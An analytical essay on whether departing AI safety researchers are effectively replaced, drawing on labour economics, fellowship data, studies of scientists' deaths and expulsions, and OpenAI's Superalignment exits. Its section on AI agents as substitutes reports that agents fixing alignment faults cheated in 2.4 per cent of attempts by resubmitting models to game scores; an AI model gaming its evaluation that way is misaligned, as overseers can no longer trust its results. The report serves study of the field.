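When a donor stops funding a research group, another donor can send the same sum the next day. An employer that loses a researcher has to find someone who can do the work and will accept the pay. In most labour markets, pay rises when workers are scarce, which helps attract people from other fields.

### When pay adjusts and when it doesn't

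When someone leaves a market in which pay adjusts, the expected fall in headcount is *e*ₔ / (*e*ₛ + *e*ₔ) of a worker, where *e*ₛ and *e*ₔ are the elasticities of supply and demand. Newcomers make up the rest:

share of headcount made up = *e*ₛ / (*e*ₛ + *e*ₔ)

If the supply elasticity is 0.5 and the demand elasticity is 1, the share of departing researchers who are replaced is 0.5/1.5, or one third. If 30 of 1,000 researchers leave, pay rises by 2 per cent, ten outsiders come in, and employers do without the other twenty.

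A demand elasticity of 1 is a natural guess for a field funded by grants, because a fixed payroll covers about 1 per cent fewer people when pay rises by 1 per cent. The supply elasticity rises over time, since hardly anyone can become an alignment researcher in six months, but over ten years students can choose different degrees. If it reaches 2 after ten years, newcomers offset two thirds of the loss.

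The result assumes that pay changes and that people respond to it. Some employers have a fixed number of posts and a queue of people who would take one at the current pay. When someone leaves, the next person in the queue takes the post, so headcount recovers fully and pay doesn't change. In other cases, everyone who could do the job already works in the field. An employer can fill a vacancy by offering higher pay, but this creates a vacancy elsewhere in the field, which stays one person short until someone new has trained.

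Headcount also overstates replacement when newcomers are less suited to the work than the people who left. If they produce 60 per cent as much, replacing a third of the people who left restores a fifth of the lost output, and replacing all of them restores 60 per cent.

The gap may be much larger for the best people. In *The repugnant conclusion about effective altruism*, Dahlgren recalls Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, saying that his top one or two mentees produced something like ten times as much research as the others. This is a second-hand memory of one mentor's impression. For example, if two mentees in a group of ten produce 10 units each and the other eight produce 1 each, the average is 2.8. If a newcomer of average ability replaces one of the top two, the group recovers only 28 per cent of the output it lost. Replacing one of the other eight with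 the same newcomer would increase the group's output.

A management post can also be filled by someone poorly suited to it. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of what organisations have published about hiring, Zurek (2026) points out that when the search for a departing leader's successor drags on, a researcher may step in out of duty rather than because they suit the role. From outside, the organisation appears to have replaced its leader, but it has also lost some or all of a researcher's time.

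### A queue of junior researchers

AI safety seems to have more junior candidates than places. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, had roughly 20 times as many applications as three years earlier. For the summer 2026 programme, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 804 of 2,203 applicants reached the stage at which mentors choose, and that mentors ranked 189 of those. MATS made offers to 126, or 5.7 per cent of applicants, and put the other 63 on a waiting list. If a fellow drops out, MATS can therefore turn to someone a mentor has already judged good enough, although that person may have joined another programme by then.

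Many other fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, according to Zurek, who still expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to graduate from research programmes in 2026. By comparison, the field had about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, of whom some 600 did technical work. If the technical workforce keeps growing at its recent rate of about 21 per cent a year, it will add around 130 posts in the next year. These counts leave out many academics and company engineers, but even if the true number of new posts were five times as high, there would be about three graduating fellows for each one.

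MATS, however, reports that 80 per cent of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work in AI safety. If the same share of the 2026 fellows did so, the field would gain at least 1,600 people and more than double in a year. But graduates of the newer and less prestigious programmes will probably find such work less often, and some alumni counted as working in AI safety are probably in further fellowships, doctoral programmes or companies that the headcounts leave out.

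Advertised jobs also suggest that people are waiting for openings. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open roles in June 2026 at eight AI safety organisations, excluding the leading AI companies. Only 6 per cent, about four roles, were open to people at the start of their careers.

Having many applicants doesn't guarantee that the next-best one is good enough. Many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, which suggests that they would rather leave places empty than lower their minimum standard. Organisations looking for generalists to run operations can get hundreds of applicants and find almost nobody suitable. However, Zurek thinks that programmes reject many promising junior researchers more or less by chance, because reviewers have little time for each application and even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well. If so, the next-best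 candidate is often about as good as the one who got the place.

### A shortage of senior people

However, when John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, they said they lacked senior researchers who could supervise juniors, so they hired only people who needed little supervision. They relied heavily on references from trusted colleagues, or on having worked with the candidate themselves. A capable replacement from outside these networks may therefore be unable to prove that they can do the job.

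Some posts are hard to fill because the people who could do them want to do something else. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) lists research managers, executives who have run teams of 30 or more, and experienced operations staff. Research managers don't need to be excellent researchers, but most people who join the field for its mission want to do research rather than manage it. When hiring heads of operations, employers typically have to choose between juniors who care about AI safety and experienced managers who don't. Government posts narrow the choice further by requiring candidates to live in Washington or Brussels, hold a particular citizenship or pass a security clearance.

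There is less independent evidence for the shortage than the number of reports suggests. 80,000 Hours mainly passed on the views of Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS. Kidd also advised on Teichman's report, and Zurek relied on both Kidd and Teichman. MATS raises money to train researchers, so it has an interest in describing a shortage of them. But what the employers say fits the job advertisements, in which 46 per cent of the 69 roles had a senior title. It also fits the behaviour of AI companies, which pay large sums to keep experienced staff.

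Teichman found that a few large organisations had room for more people but couldn't hire them because of internal limits on headcount. Vacancies there don't fit the pattern of either a queue or a shortage of candidates. If a researcher leaves such a team, it can use the freed place to hire someone it already wanted.

### The limit set by mentors

The shortage of senior people also limits how many people the field can usefully hire from the queue. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, even when there is money to employ more. Suppose a senior researcher produces 100 units a year and supervises three juniors, who each produce 30 units with supervision and 10 without. If the senior researcher leaves and nobody takes over the supervision, the loss is 100 + 3 × 20 = 160 units a year. If a junior leaves instead, the senior researcher can supervise the next person in the queue.

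In summer 2025, MATS supported 98 fellows with 57 mentors, or 1.7 fellows for each mentor. A year later it was placing about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors. Having so few fellows per mentor suggests that mentors' time is scarce. But a lack of volunteers can't have been the only limit, because 115 people applied to be mentors in 2025, twice as many as took part. The applicants who didn't take part may have been less experienced, or MATS may have lacked the money or space for more fellows. Employers say they are short of people to manage staff, but managing an employee for years is a bigger commitment than guiding a fellow for ten weeks.

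The formula for a single post, *s* = *p*(*q* − *d*), illustrates how junior and senior departures differ. For a junior researcher, suppose the chance of filling the post (*p*) is 0.95, the replacement produces 90 per cent as much as the leaver (*q*), and the field loses 5 per cent of the leaver's output elsewhere (*d*). The offset share (*s*) is then 0.95 × (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 0.81. For a senior researcher, with assumed values of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4, it is 0.6 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.18. Nobody has measured these inputs, but the evidence on hiring supports a large gap between junior and senior posts.

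### Pay and the pools outside the field

AI companies can pay much more than nonprofits. Fellows at Anthropic get $3,850 a week, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. That is about $16,700 a month, whereas MATS pays $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel. According to Transformer, the average computer science doctoral stipend is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. The companies pay far more to people they particularly want to keep. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI has paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million.

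Even so, companies lose many people. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had kept 80 per cent of the employees it had hired over the previous two years, Google DeepMind 78 per cent and OpenAI 67 per cent. These figures cover all staff, not just safety teams, but they show that finding replacements is routine for these companies. Their fellowships help, because a company can watch candidates work for months before it has a vacancy. Anthropic says over 35 per cent of its past fellows joined the company full-time to work on safety.

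A company that can outbid every other employer is likely to fill its own safety posts. If it hires from nonprofits, however, replacements can still offset only a small share of the field's loss. A nonprofit that loses someone to a company usually can't match the offer, so it depends on candidates who accept lower pay because they value its independence or mission.

Companies can also fill some safety posts from within, and the field loses no safety researcher if the person had been doing other work. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the industry's safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight, far fewer than the staff who make the systems more powerful. Teichman found that companies rely heavily on their existing engineers, who already know the code, for jobs that put safety methods into working products. These engineers can replace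 a departed colleague who did similar work, but they are less able to replace someone who led an unusual line of research.

Consultancies are another possible source of researchers. For *How much technical talent is there?* (2026), Schons, Bermejo and colleagues searched for people with strong machine learning research skills at 403 consulting firms with about 3.3 million employees in total. They estimated that there were 1,121, nearly twice the technical AI safety workforce, with an 80 per cent confidence interval from 252 to 3,165. They also invited eight firms to a three-day trial, in which each had to extend an existing codebase with a method for removing dangerous knowledge from a model. They recommended three firms and conditionally recommended two others. Prices across the eight ranged from nothing to $350 an hour.

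The estimate is fragile because it depends heavily on how the statistical model corrects for false positives. The screening method wrongly flags about 7 per cent of people who aren't researchers, and 7 per cent of 3.3 million is far more than the number of actual researchers. A simpler version of the method, which the team used where it had less data, found only nine machine learning researchers among Anthropic's 2,000 employees. The work trial is better evidence that some firms can do the work, though eight firms are not many. The firms also preferred to have an outside senior researcher set the direction, so they could replace a departed engineer more easily than a research lead.

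### Whether more money buys more research

If a field has few qualified people, employers with more money may pay them more rather than hire more of them. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of scientists responds only slowly to pay. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee used a US government household survey and found that federal research spending significantly raised the pay of scientists and engineers, especially in fields close to defence such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that estimates that ignore these pay rises may overstate the effect of research spending by 30 to 50 per cent. Firms without federal money also had to pay their scientists more, so government spending displaced some private research.

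The supply elasticity determines how the money is split between higher pay and more staff. If a field's payroll grows by 10 per cent and the elasticity is 0.5, pay rises by about 6.7 per cent and headcount by about 3.3 per cent, so two thirds of the money goes into higher pay for roughly the same people.

When a donor leaves, the same reasoning suggests that pay falls, the remaining donors can afford more researchers, and research shrinks by less than spending. This offset is probably smaller in AI safety than it was in American science, because AI safety researchers can earn more at AI companies, whose pay doesn't depend on philanthropy. A nonprofit that cuts salaries after losing a donor is likely to lose staff, so it may do better to close some posts and maintain pay for the rest.

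Goolsbee's finding also suggests that if a senior researcher leaves and several funders respond by raising salaries for senior posts, they may mostly be paying existing researchers more to change jobs. Funding training or supervision adds researchers, but only after several years.

### AI systems as substitutes

An employer might also replace a researcher with software. The best evidence so far comes from an Anthropic paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned teams of AI agents to fix ten known faults in language models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy), and obeying disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks).

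Five agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program then tested the result, and the agents shared their scores and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed, combined across three to five tests. For all ten faults, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a further test they had never seen.

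For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to design a method. They proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the graphics processors, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. With the processors still excluded, a full 48-hour run with five agents would cost about $960, less than one researcher's pay for an eight-hour day.

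The contest favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Each human idea was tried only once, and its creator had no chance to see the result and improve the idea. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. On three of the seven faults, every human idea either failed to improve the score or damaged the model's other abilities too much to count, so the agents had little to beat. The human participants may also have been weaker than the best researchers at AI companies.

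A more practical test used a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, an agent running on the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 raised that version's score on the ten faults to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The score covers only the faults the agent was told to fix, and the researchers didn't check whether the gains would survive extensive further training.

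The biggest limit is the choice of problem. People had already identified the ten faults and built ways to measure them, so the agents could always measure their progress. Much alignment research is about problems that nobody can yet measure, such as how to check the work of a system with more knowledge than its supervisor. An agent's mistakes on those problems could go unnoticed. Even with clear tests, the agents cheated in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. People are still needed to design the tests and watch for cheating.

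These abilities are also changing fast. When Schons and colleagues gave their 2025 consultancy trial to agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, every run scored between 30 and 40 per cent, below the 50 per cent needed for even a conditional recommendation. The task differed from Anthropic's, so comparing the two results doesn't measure progress directly, but a judgement about which jobs AI can do may be out of date within a year.

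An AI system that can do a departing researcher's work raises the offset share only if the employer uses it more than it would have if the researcher had stayed. If a team already runs as many agents as its computing budget allows, those agents don't offset any of the loss. If the team spends the researcher's $200,000 salary on more agents, it gets up to 50,000 agent-hours at $4 an hour, not counting the cost of the processors. How much of the researcher's work these extra hours replace depends on whether the team has enough well-defined problems for the agents and enough people to check the results.

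AI probably makes researchers who run experiments easier to replace, but may make those who choose the experiments harder to replace. Teichman's interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. They also said experienced engineers benefited more from AI tools, because juniors often accepted badly designed code. If a senior researcher directs fifty agents instead of three assistants, more work stops or goes wrong when that person leaves.

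### How hiring compares with giving

| | Replacing a researcher | Replacing a donor |
|---|---|---|
| Price signal | Employers can raise pay until someone accepts | No price rises, so other donors have to learn of the gap |
| Divisibility | Usually one whole person or nobody | Several donors can each cover a part |
| Speed | Months to recruit, years to train | A day to transfer money, often months to assess a grant |
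| Differences in quality | Large | Small for the money, large for the judgement behind it |
| Who chooses | The employer | Each remaining donor separately |
| Motive | Pay, interest in the work and concern about AI | Concern about AI and satisfaction from one's own gift |

When a researcher leaves, the employer usually has a reason to find a replacement and a salary to offer. A group that loses a donor also has a reason to find a replacement, but it can only ask other donors, none of whom is responsible for filling the gap. This is a major reason to expect others to fill a junior research post more reliably than they replace a grant of the same size.

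People's motives can help or hinder replacement in both hiring and giving. Donors who care only about the total given to a cause give more when someone else stops, while donors who value their own gift respond less. Similarly, a researcher who mainly wants the problem solved might take a management job after hearing that it is vacant, but one who wants to do the research personally will stay in research, however badly the field needs managers.

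Departures of people and of money also affect each other. When a researcher leaves and the post stays empty, the employer still has the salary and can spend it on computing power, a junior researcher or another project. If that spending is worth a fraction *r* of the leaver's output, the offset share becomes:

*s* = *p*(*q* − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*r*

With the senior researcher's values above and *r* at 0.2, the share rises from 0.18 to 0.26 (0.18 + 0.4 × 0.2). The freed salary is worth less when the field already has more money than it can use well. If a shortage of grantmakers and research leads is holding back good projects, another $200,000 may do very little.

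When a donor leaves and nobody replaces the money, the group may have to close the posts the donor funded, and the researchers who held them can fill vacancies elsewhere. Suppose the donor funded one senior and one junior researcher. The senior researcher joins another safety group that had the money for a research lead but couldn't find one, so the field keeps most of that person's work. The junior researcher also finds a new post, but takes it from another applicant who would have done it almost as well, so the field ends up with one fewer junior researcher.

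If the donor had stayed and the two researchers had left the field instead, the group could have replaced the junior researcher within weeks but might have searched for a year for a senior one. The field therefore tends to lose most from a researcher's exit when that person is senior. When a donor leaves, the field can lose more of the junior work, because senior researchers can find other posts. This point about donors holds only if the researchers who lose their posts stay in AI safety. Some of those who lost FTX money had to give up their research, and a senior researcher whose post disappears may well get the best offer from a company that wants to make its models more capable.

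## What deaths and forced exits in other fields show about replacing researchers

The offset shares of 0.81 for a junior researcher and 0.18 for a senior one were based on assumed values. Economists have measured parts of the replacement process in other fields by studying departures unrelated to how the work was going.

Resignations are poor evidence of how a departure affects a team, because people often leave teams that are already in trouble and because colleagues choose each other. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2008) points out that productive scientists tend to work alongside other productive scientists. Comparing scientists who have strong colleagues with scientists who have weak ones therefore credits the colleagues with some of the scientists' own ability. Many collaborations also become more productive for some years and then fade, so a team's output may fall after a departure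 that did no harm.

Studying sudden deaths or political purges avoids most of these problems, since neither depends on whether the team was doing well. Economists compare the people left behind with similar people who lost nobody. Suppose the coauthors of a scientist who died go from ten papers a year to eight, while similar coauthors of a living scientist go from ten to nine. The death reduced their output by one paper a year, since it would have fallen by one anyway. This method, called difference-in-differences, works if the two groups' output would have changed by the same amount without the death. Economists usually check whether it did so in the years before the death.

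### What collaborators lose

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) applied the method to 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, at an average age of 57, while still active in research. They had 5,267 coauthors on medical school faculties, about 47 each. Azoulay and colleagues matched nearly all of these coauthors with people who had worked with an eminent scientist who didn't die. The two people in each pair were at similar career stages and had similar past output and similar histories of working with their eminent scientist.

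After the death, the coauthors' output, with papers in widely cited journals counted more heavily, fell by about 8 per cent relative to the comparison group. Part of that fall came from lost joint papers with the star. Without those papers, the fall was about 5 per cent. It took three or four years to become statistically significant, and there was no sign of a recovery afterwards. As a check, the economists assigned random false dates of death to members of the comparison group and found no effect.

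A 5 per cent loss across 47 coauthors adds up to the full output of about two and a half average coauthors. This somewhat overstates the damage, because a lost paper is counted once for each of these coauthors on it. Even so, estimating an eminent researcher's direct impact (*V*) from their own papers leaves out a good deal of it. The surviving colleagues produced less instead of filling the gap, so their contribution to the offset share was negative.

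Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors had mainly lost a source of ideas, although they couldn't rule out that some stars had helped them with journal editors. The fall was steepest for coauthors whose subjects overlapped most with the star's. Working in the same institution made no clear difference, and neither did the star's connections to the panels that award government grants. Losing a skill that teams couldn't find elsewhere can't fully explain the fall, because the typical coauthor had last published with the star nine years before the death. The closest collaborators, who had written at least ten papers with the star, seem to have increased their work with other people by about 6 per cent, though the estimate is imprecise and the increase made up for only part of what they lost.

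The result applies to star scientists, and the economists expected smaller effects for ordinary scientists. Coauthors of the most heavily cited quarter of stars lost about 11 per cent of their output, while coauthors of the other stars lost about 3 per cent, a difference that is barely statistically significant.

In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) used American tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012 to follow the co-inventors of people who died prematurely. Jaravel and colleagues reported 4,714 such deaths in a 2015 draft, so the sample is much larger than the 112 life scientists. It is also not limited to stars. Eight years after a death, co-inventors' earnings were 4 per cent lower, and their citation-weighted patents 15 per cent lower, than they would otherwise have been.

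The effect came from close-knit teams, whose members became more valuable to each other the longer they worked together. Disruption at the employer didn't explain most of it, and neither did the loss of a better inventor's guidance. Jaravel and colleagues call what these teams build up team-specific capital. An employer can't restore it by hiring someone equally able, because the newcomer hasn't spent those years with the team. Even an excellent replacement would therefore start with a low *q* in the formula for a single post, *s* = *p*(*q* − *d*). Eight years was evidently not long enough for the co-inventors to make up the loss with other people.

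### Who takes over the subject

A field can recover from a scientist's death even if the scientist's colleagues don't. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2015) tracked research fields rather than individual researchers after the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. About half died after a long illness, but the main results also held for sudden deaths alone.

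For each of these scientists, the economists took every paper from the five years before death that listed the scientist as last author, the usual position for the head of a laboratory. They used an algorithm from PubMed, the main database of medical research, to find all the papers on closely related topics, and treated each set as a small subfield. This gave them 3,076 subfields that had lost a star, which they compared with 31,142 built around similar papers by eminent scientists who were still alive. They left out the stars' own papers, so the figures show only how everyone else responded.

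Papers by the star's past collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Both effects grew with time. By the fifth year, the extra papers from non-collaborators made up for the missing ones from collaborators. Government grants followed much the same pattern.

The two studies of life scientists are compatible because collaborators write only about 11 per cent of a subfield's papers at the time of the death. Out of every 100 papers by people other than the star, collaborators would have written 11 and others 89 if the star had lived. After the death, collaborators write 8.7 and others 96.7, a total of about 105. So losing a coauthor can leave a scientist permanently worse off, even while strangers more than make up for the papers that scientist no longer writes.

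Most of these non-collaborators had published little or nothing in the subfield before, so they weren't the star's old rivals. They worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on more recent research and mostly didn't build on the star's papers. Their extra papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited, while the number of little-cited papers they published stayed the same or fell slightly.

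The evidence is too weak to conclude that the field fully replaces a star who dies. The overall rise in papers was estimated at about 5 per cent, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that there was any rise. The total also excludes the star's own papers. If a star used to write ten papers a year in a subfield where others wrote 100, five extra papers would replace half of the star's output, an offset share of 0.5. If the star had written only four, the same five would more than replace them.

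The answer also depends on how broadly the field is defined. Azoulay and colleagues found that the newcomers didn't publish more in total, but wrote more in the dead star's subfield and less in others. For the subfield, *d* is zero, because the newcomers' old work was somewhere else. For biomedicine as a whole, *d* is about as large as *q*, so the newcomers restore almost nothing unless their new papers are better than the ones they gave up. The high citation counts suggest that they might be, but nobody has made the comparison, because the papers they gave up were never written.

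### Whether stars keep others out

If outsiders with good ideas arrive only after a star dies, the star may have been keeping them away. Azoulay and colleagues think so, and write that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". It seems more likely that outsiders saw little point in challenging such a prominent figure than that stars deliberately obstructed them. Most of the entry came in subfields whose star had been especially accomplished. Only three of the 452 stars had sat on a grant panel in their last five years, and only three had edited a journal.

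Entry also seemed weaker where the star's collaborators formed a tight group, sat on grant panels or held much of the subfield's funding. The differences are all in the same direction, but several are too small to distinguish from chance.

These findings don't show that science would gain from losing its leaders. The newcomers gave the biggest boost to subfields whose star had been losing momentum, and the comparison covers only the end of a career, leaving out the decades in which the star built the subject. The economists also suggest that gatekeeping could help a field in its early years, when people need shared assumptions and methods to build on each other's work.

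### Scientists expelled from German universities

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to remove Jews and people it considered politically unreliable from the civil service, which included most German professors. By the end of 1934 it had dismissed about 14 per cent of the country's university physicists, 13 per cent of its chemists and 18 per cent of its mathematicians, including Albert Einstein and John von Neumann. Waldinger followed everyone who taught these three subjects at Germany's 33 universities and technical universities from 1925 to 1938, and could compare departments that lost many people with those that lost nobody.

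*Peer effects in science* (Waldinger 2012) reports that the scientists who stayed were no less productive after losing colleagues from their department, or even from their own specialism within it. This held even when the lost colleagues had been outstanding.

In the 2008 draft, however, losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a scientist's output by 12.5 per cent in physics and 16.5 per cent in chemistry. The whole effect came from pairs who had written together within the previous four years. Among the American life scientists, recent coauthors lost only slightly more output than other coauthors, and the difference could easily have been chance. Still, both sets of results suggest that managers can better predict which colleagues a departure will hurt from who worked with the leaver than from who sat nearby.

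German departments did not recover quickly from the dismissals, even though most of the remaining staff carried on as before. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared the dismissals with the damage from Allied bombing in the Second World War. A 10 per cent loss of scientists reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output normally varies), and the reduction persisted in the long run. A 10 per cent loss of buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect didn't last. Together, the studies suggest that the departments lost the work the dismissed scientists themselves would have done and never found equally good replacements.

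However, the departments lost more than physics or mathematics did, because many of the dismissed scientists kept working abroad, as Einstein and von Neumann did in the United States. The German figures show a low offset share for the employer but don't include what the exiles went on to do (*N*).

### When employers can hire from outside, and when a field is full

These studies look mainly at research output. Simon Jäger and Jörg Heining's *How Substitutable Are Workers?* looks at wages in German firms after an employee dies unexpectedly, and covers ordinary workers as well as specialists. If a firm could hire an equally good replacement at the going wage, the pay of the dead worker's colleagues would not change. But their pay rose on average compared with pay at similar firms where nobody had died, and they became more likely to stay. The firms apparently valued their existing workers more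 than anyone they could hire.

The pay rises went mostly to people in the dead worker's occupation, who could take over some of the work. When a manager or highly skilled specialist died, workers in other occupations tended to earn less, presumably because they had depended on that person. Outside hires were a better substitute where many people nearby had the right skills, so firms had to rely more on their own staff to replace highly specialised workers in thin labour markets. This fits the difference between junior and senior AI safety posts, although wages measure only what an employer will pay to keep someone, not how much of the dead worker's output the firm recovered.

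Arrivals provide a test in the opposite direction. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its mathematicians moved to the United States, which suddenly increased competition much more in some specialisms than in others. George Borjas and Kirk Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* found that Americans whose work overlapped most with Soviet strengths published less afterwards than other Americans did. The newcomers' papers roughly filled the gap, with little evidence that total output grew much. In later work on the same migration, Borjas and Doran found that Americans tended to move out of the specialisms the newcomers had entered.

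The likely reason is that university posts and space in good journals didn't grow with the number of mathematicians. An extra person then mostly displaces someone, and a departure should mostly let someone in. Germany after 1933 seems to be an exception because it had expelled some of the best scientists in the world. Its universities had posts to fill, but people who could replace those scientists weren't readily available.

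The case of the mathematicians is therefore probably a good guide to junior posts in AI safety, which have more applicants than openings. The German case is the closer comparison for senior posts, if experienced researchers are as scarce as employers say.

### What carries over to AI safety

The finding most likely to apply to AI safety is that a departure hurts close collaborators for years. It appears among life scientists, inventors and (in draft results) German physicists and chemists, in different countries and periods. Nothing about AI safety suggests its teams would be an exception. Even if an employer fills a senior post within six months, the leaver's collaborators will probably do somewhat less than before, and a calculation based only on the post will leave out that loss.

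The influx of outsiders is harder to apply to AI safety. American medical schools had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, so a subfield that lost its star could draw on many trained people doing similar work. AI safety's full-time workforce is less than 1 per cent of that size, and a successor who comes from another safety project leaves a gap there. For a similar recovery, AI safety would probably need to recruit from ordinary machine learning, and those recruits would need time to learn which safety problems matter.

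Some kinds of safety research are also hard for outsiders to enter. Azoulay and colleagues warn that insiders are more likely to take over in fields that depend on expensive equipment. Their own data offer little support for this, since subfields with many clinical trials, the closest equivalent in medicine, showed effects of similar size, though the sample was small. But in AI, access can be a stricter barrier than cost. Anyone who wants to study a company's unreleased model needs the company's permission, so when the leader of such a project leaves, the company decides whether anyone continues it. Theoretical work doesn't need this permission, so anyone can take it up after a researcher leaves.

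Outsiders may also take the field in a different direction. In biomedicine this looked like a benefit because the new papers were well cited. In AI safety, whether it is a benefit depends on why the departed researcher mattered. If they led one of several promising approaches to the same problem, a newcomer with a different approach may be just as useful. If they were the only person checking whether a particular safeguard works, good papers on another question won't replace that check, and citation counts wouldn't show the loss.

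### Why a delay may matter more

Most of these studies cover periods of five years or more. That is reasonable for medicine, where a discovery that arrives a few years late is still useful. In *My scientific genealogy and the Toronto ACDC Laboratory, 1988–2022*, a biomedical scientist guesses that other people would have made his notable discoveries one or two years later. This is only one person's opinion, but if he is right, his counterfactual impact was getting the results out a year or two earlier, which could still be worth a lot.

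For AI safety, a year or two could be most of the time available. A method for detecting deception in an AI system is worth much less if it arrives after companies have deployed the system it was meant to test. Suppose others replace none of a researcher's work at first, then replace steadily more until they have replaced all of it after five years. The offset share over the whole period depends on how many years matter:

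| Years that matter after the departure | Offset share over the period |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.88 |

The recovery is the same in every row. Someone who thinks the next three years will decide whether advanced AI is safe should count the departure as a loss of 70 per cent of the researcher's work over that time. Someone thinking about the next twenty years should count it as a loss of about 12 per cent. So two people can agree on all the evidence about replacement and still disagree about how much a departure matters.

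The five-year recovery is only an assumption, and AI safety could recover faster. The life scientists' coauthors may have taken three or four years to show a clear loss because they still had the star's last ideas to work on and grants that ran for three to five years. Machine learning projects often take months, so colleagues might feel a loss sooner, but a replacement could also become useful sooner. The faster pace probably helps least with senior researchers, whose loss is largest, because they still take years to train.

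### Leavers who keep working

The biggest difference is that people who leave AI safety posts are usually still alive and working. Former colleagues can ask them questions or write more papers with them, so collaborators should usually lose less than they would after a death. But a researcher who moves to a rival company may have to keep unpublished work secret, and former teammates may then get no more help than if the researcher had left the profession.

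Researchers who leave a job, unlike those who die, can go on working together. In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye studied American inventors whose employers went bankrupt. Those who had depended on their teams produced fewer and less influential patents afterwards. But inventors with a history of working together often moved to the same new firm, and those who did became more productive. If an AI safety team breaks up and its members scatter, the field may lose what they had learned about working with each other. The field may keep that knowledge if four of them start a nonprofit together, although their old employer loses all four at once and has nobody left to train their replacements.

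## What happened when AI safety researchers left

OpenAI has broken up several safety teams since 2024, and press coverage shows what happened to the positions, the work and some of the people. Reporters notice when a well-known researcher resigns but rarely when a company hires someone junior to continue the work, so public accounts probably make replacement look rarer than it is.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

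In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could stay in control of AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. The company pledged 20 per cent of its existing computing resources and hoped to succeed within four years (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*). The team's leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024.

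Leike and Sutskever seem to have left for different reasons. Leike wrote that safety had lost out to "shiny products", while Sutskever said he was leaving for a project of his own and was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI. OpenAI named successors for both positions within days. Jakub Pachocki became chief scientist, and The Decoder reported that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, would take over from Leike.

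But OpenAI dissolved the team that same month, so Schulman took over Leike's responsibilities without it. In August he left for Anthropic, which Leike had already joined, and the following February he moved to Thinking Machines Lab.

Some of the team's work continued. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI in April 2024, said that some of the remaining staff had moved to other teams where they could do similar projects. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported his estimate that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 of them remained by August. He thought the others had given up one by one, without coordinating their exits.

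Kokotajlo's estimate doesn't show how many of the people who left were replaced. The 16 appear to be those remaining from the original 30. If OpenAI had hired ten new people in the meantime, it would have had 26, making up for ten of the 14 departures in headcount. Kokotajlo was also outside the company when he made the estimate. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the company's safety record to Goldman but didn't give a figure.

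Fortune also reported that OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its computing power but never delivered it. Estimates that assume the team had this computing power will therefore overstate what OpenAI lost when the team broke up.

The field lost less than OpenAI did, because several of the researchers who left kept doing safety research elsewhere. Leike leads alignment work at Anthropic, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who also left in 2024, co-wrote Anthropic's 2026 study of AI agents that fix alignment faults. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that aims to build superintelligent AI safely, so it is debatable whether he has left safety work, as it is with Lilian Weng. Kokotajlo turned to forecasting how AI will develop.

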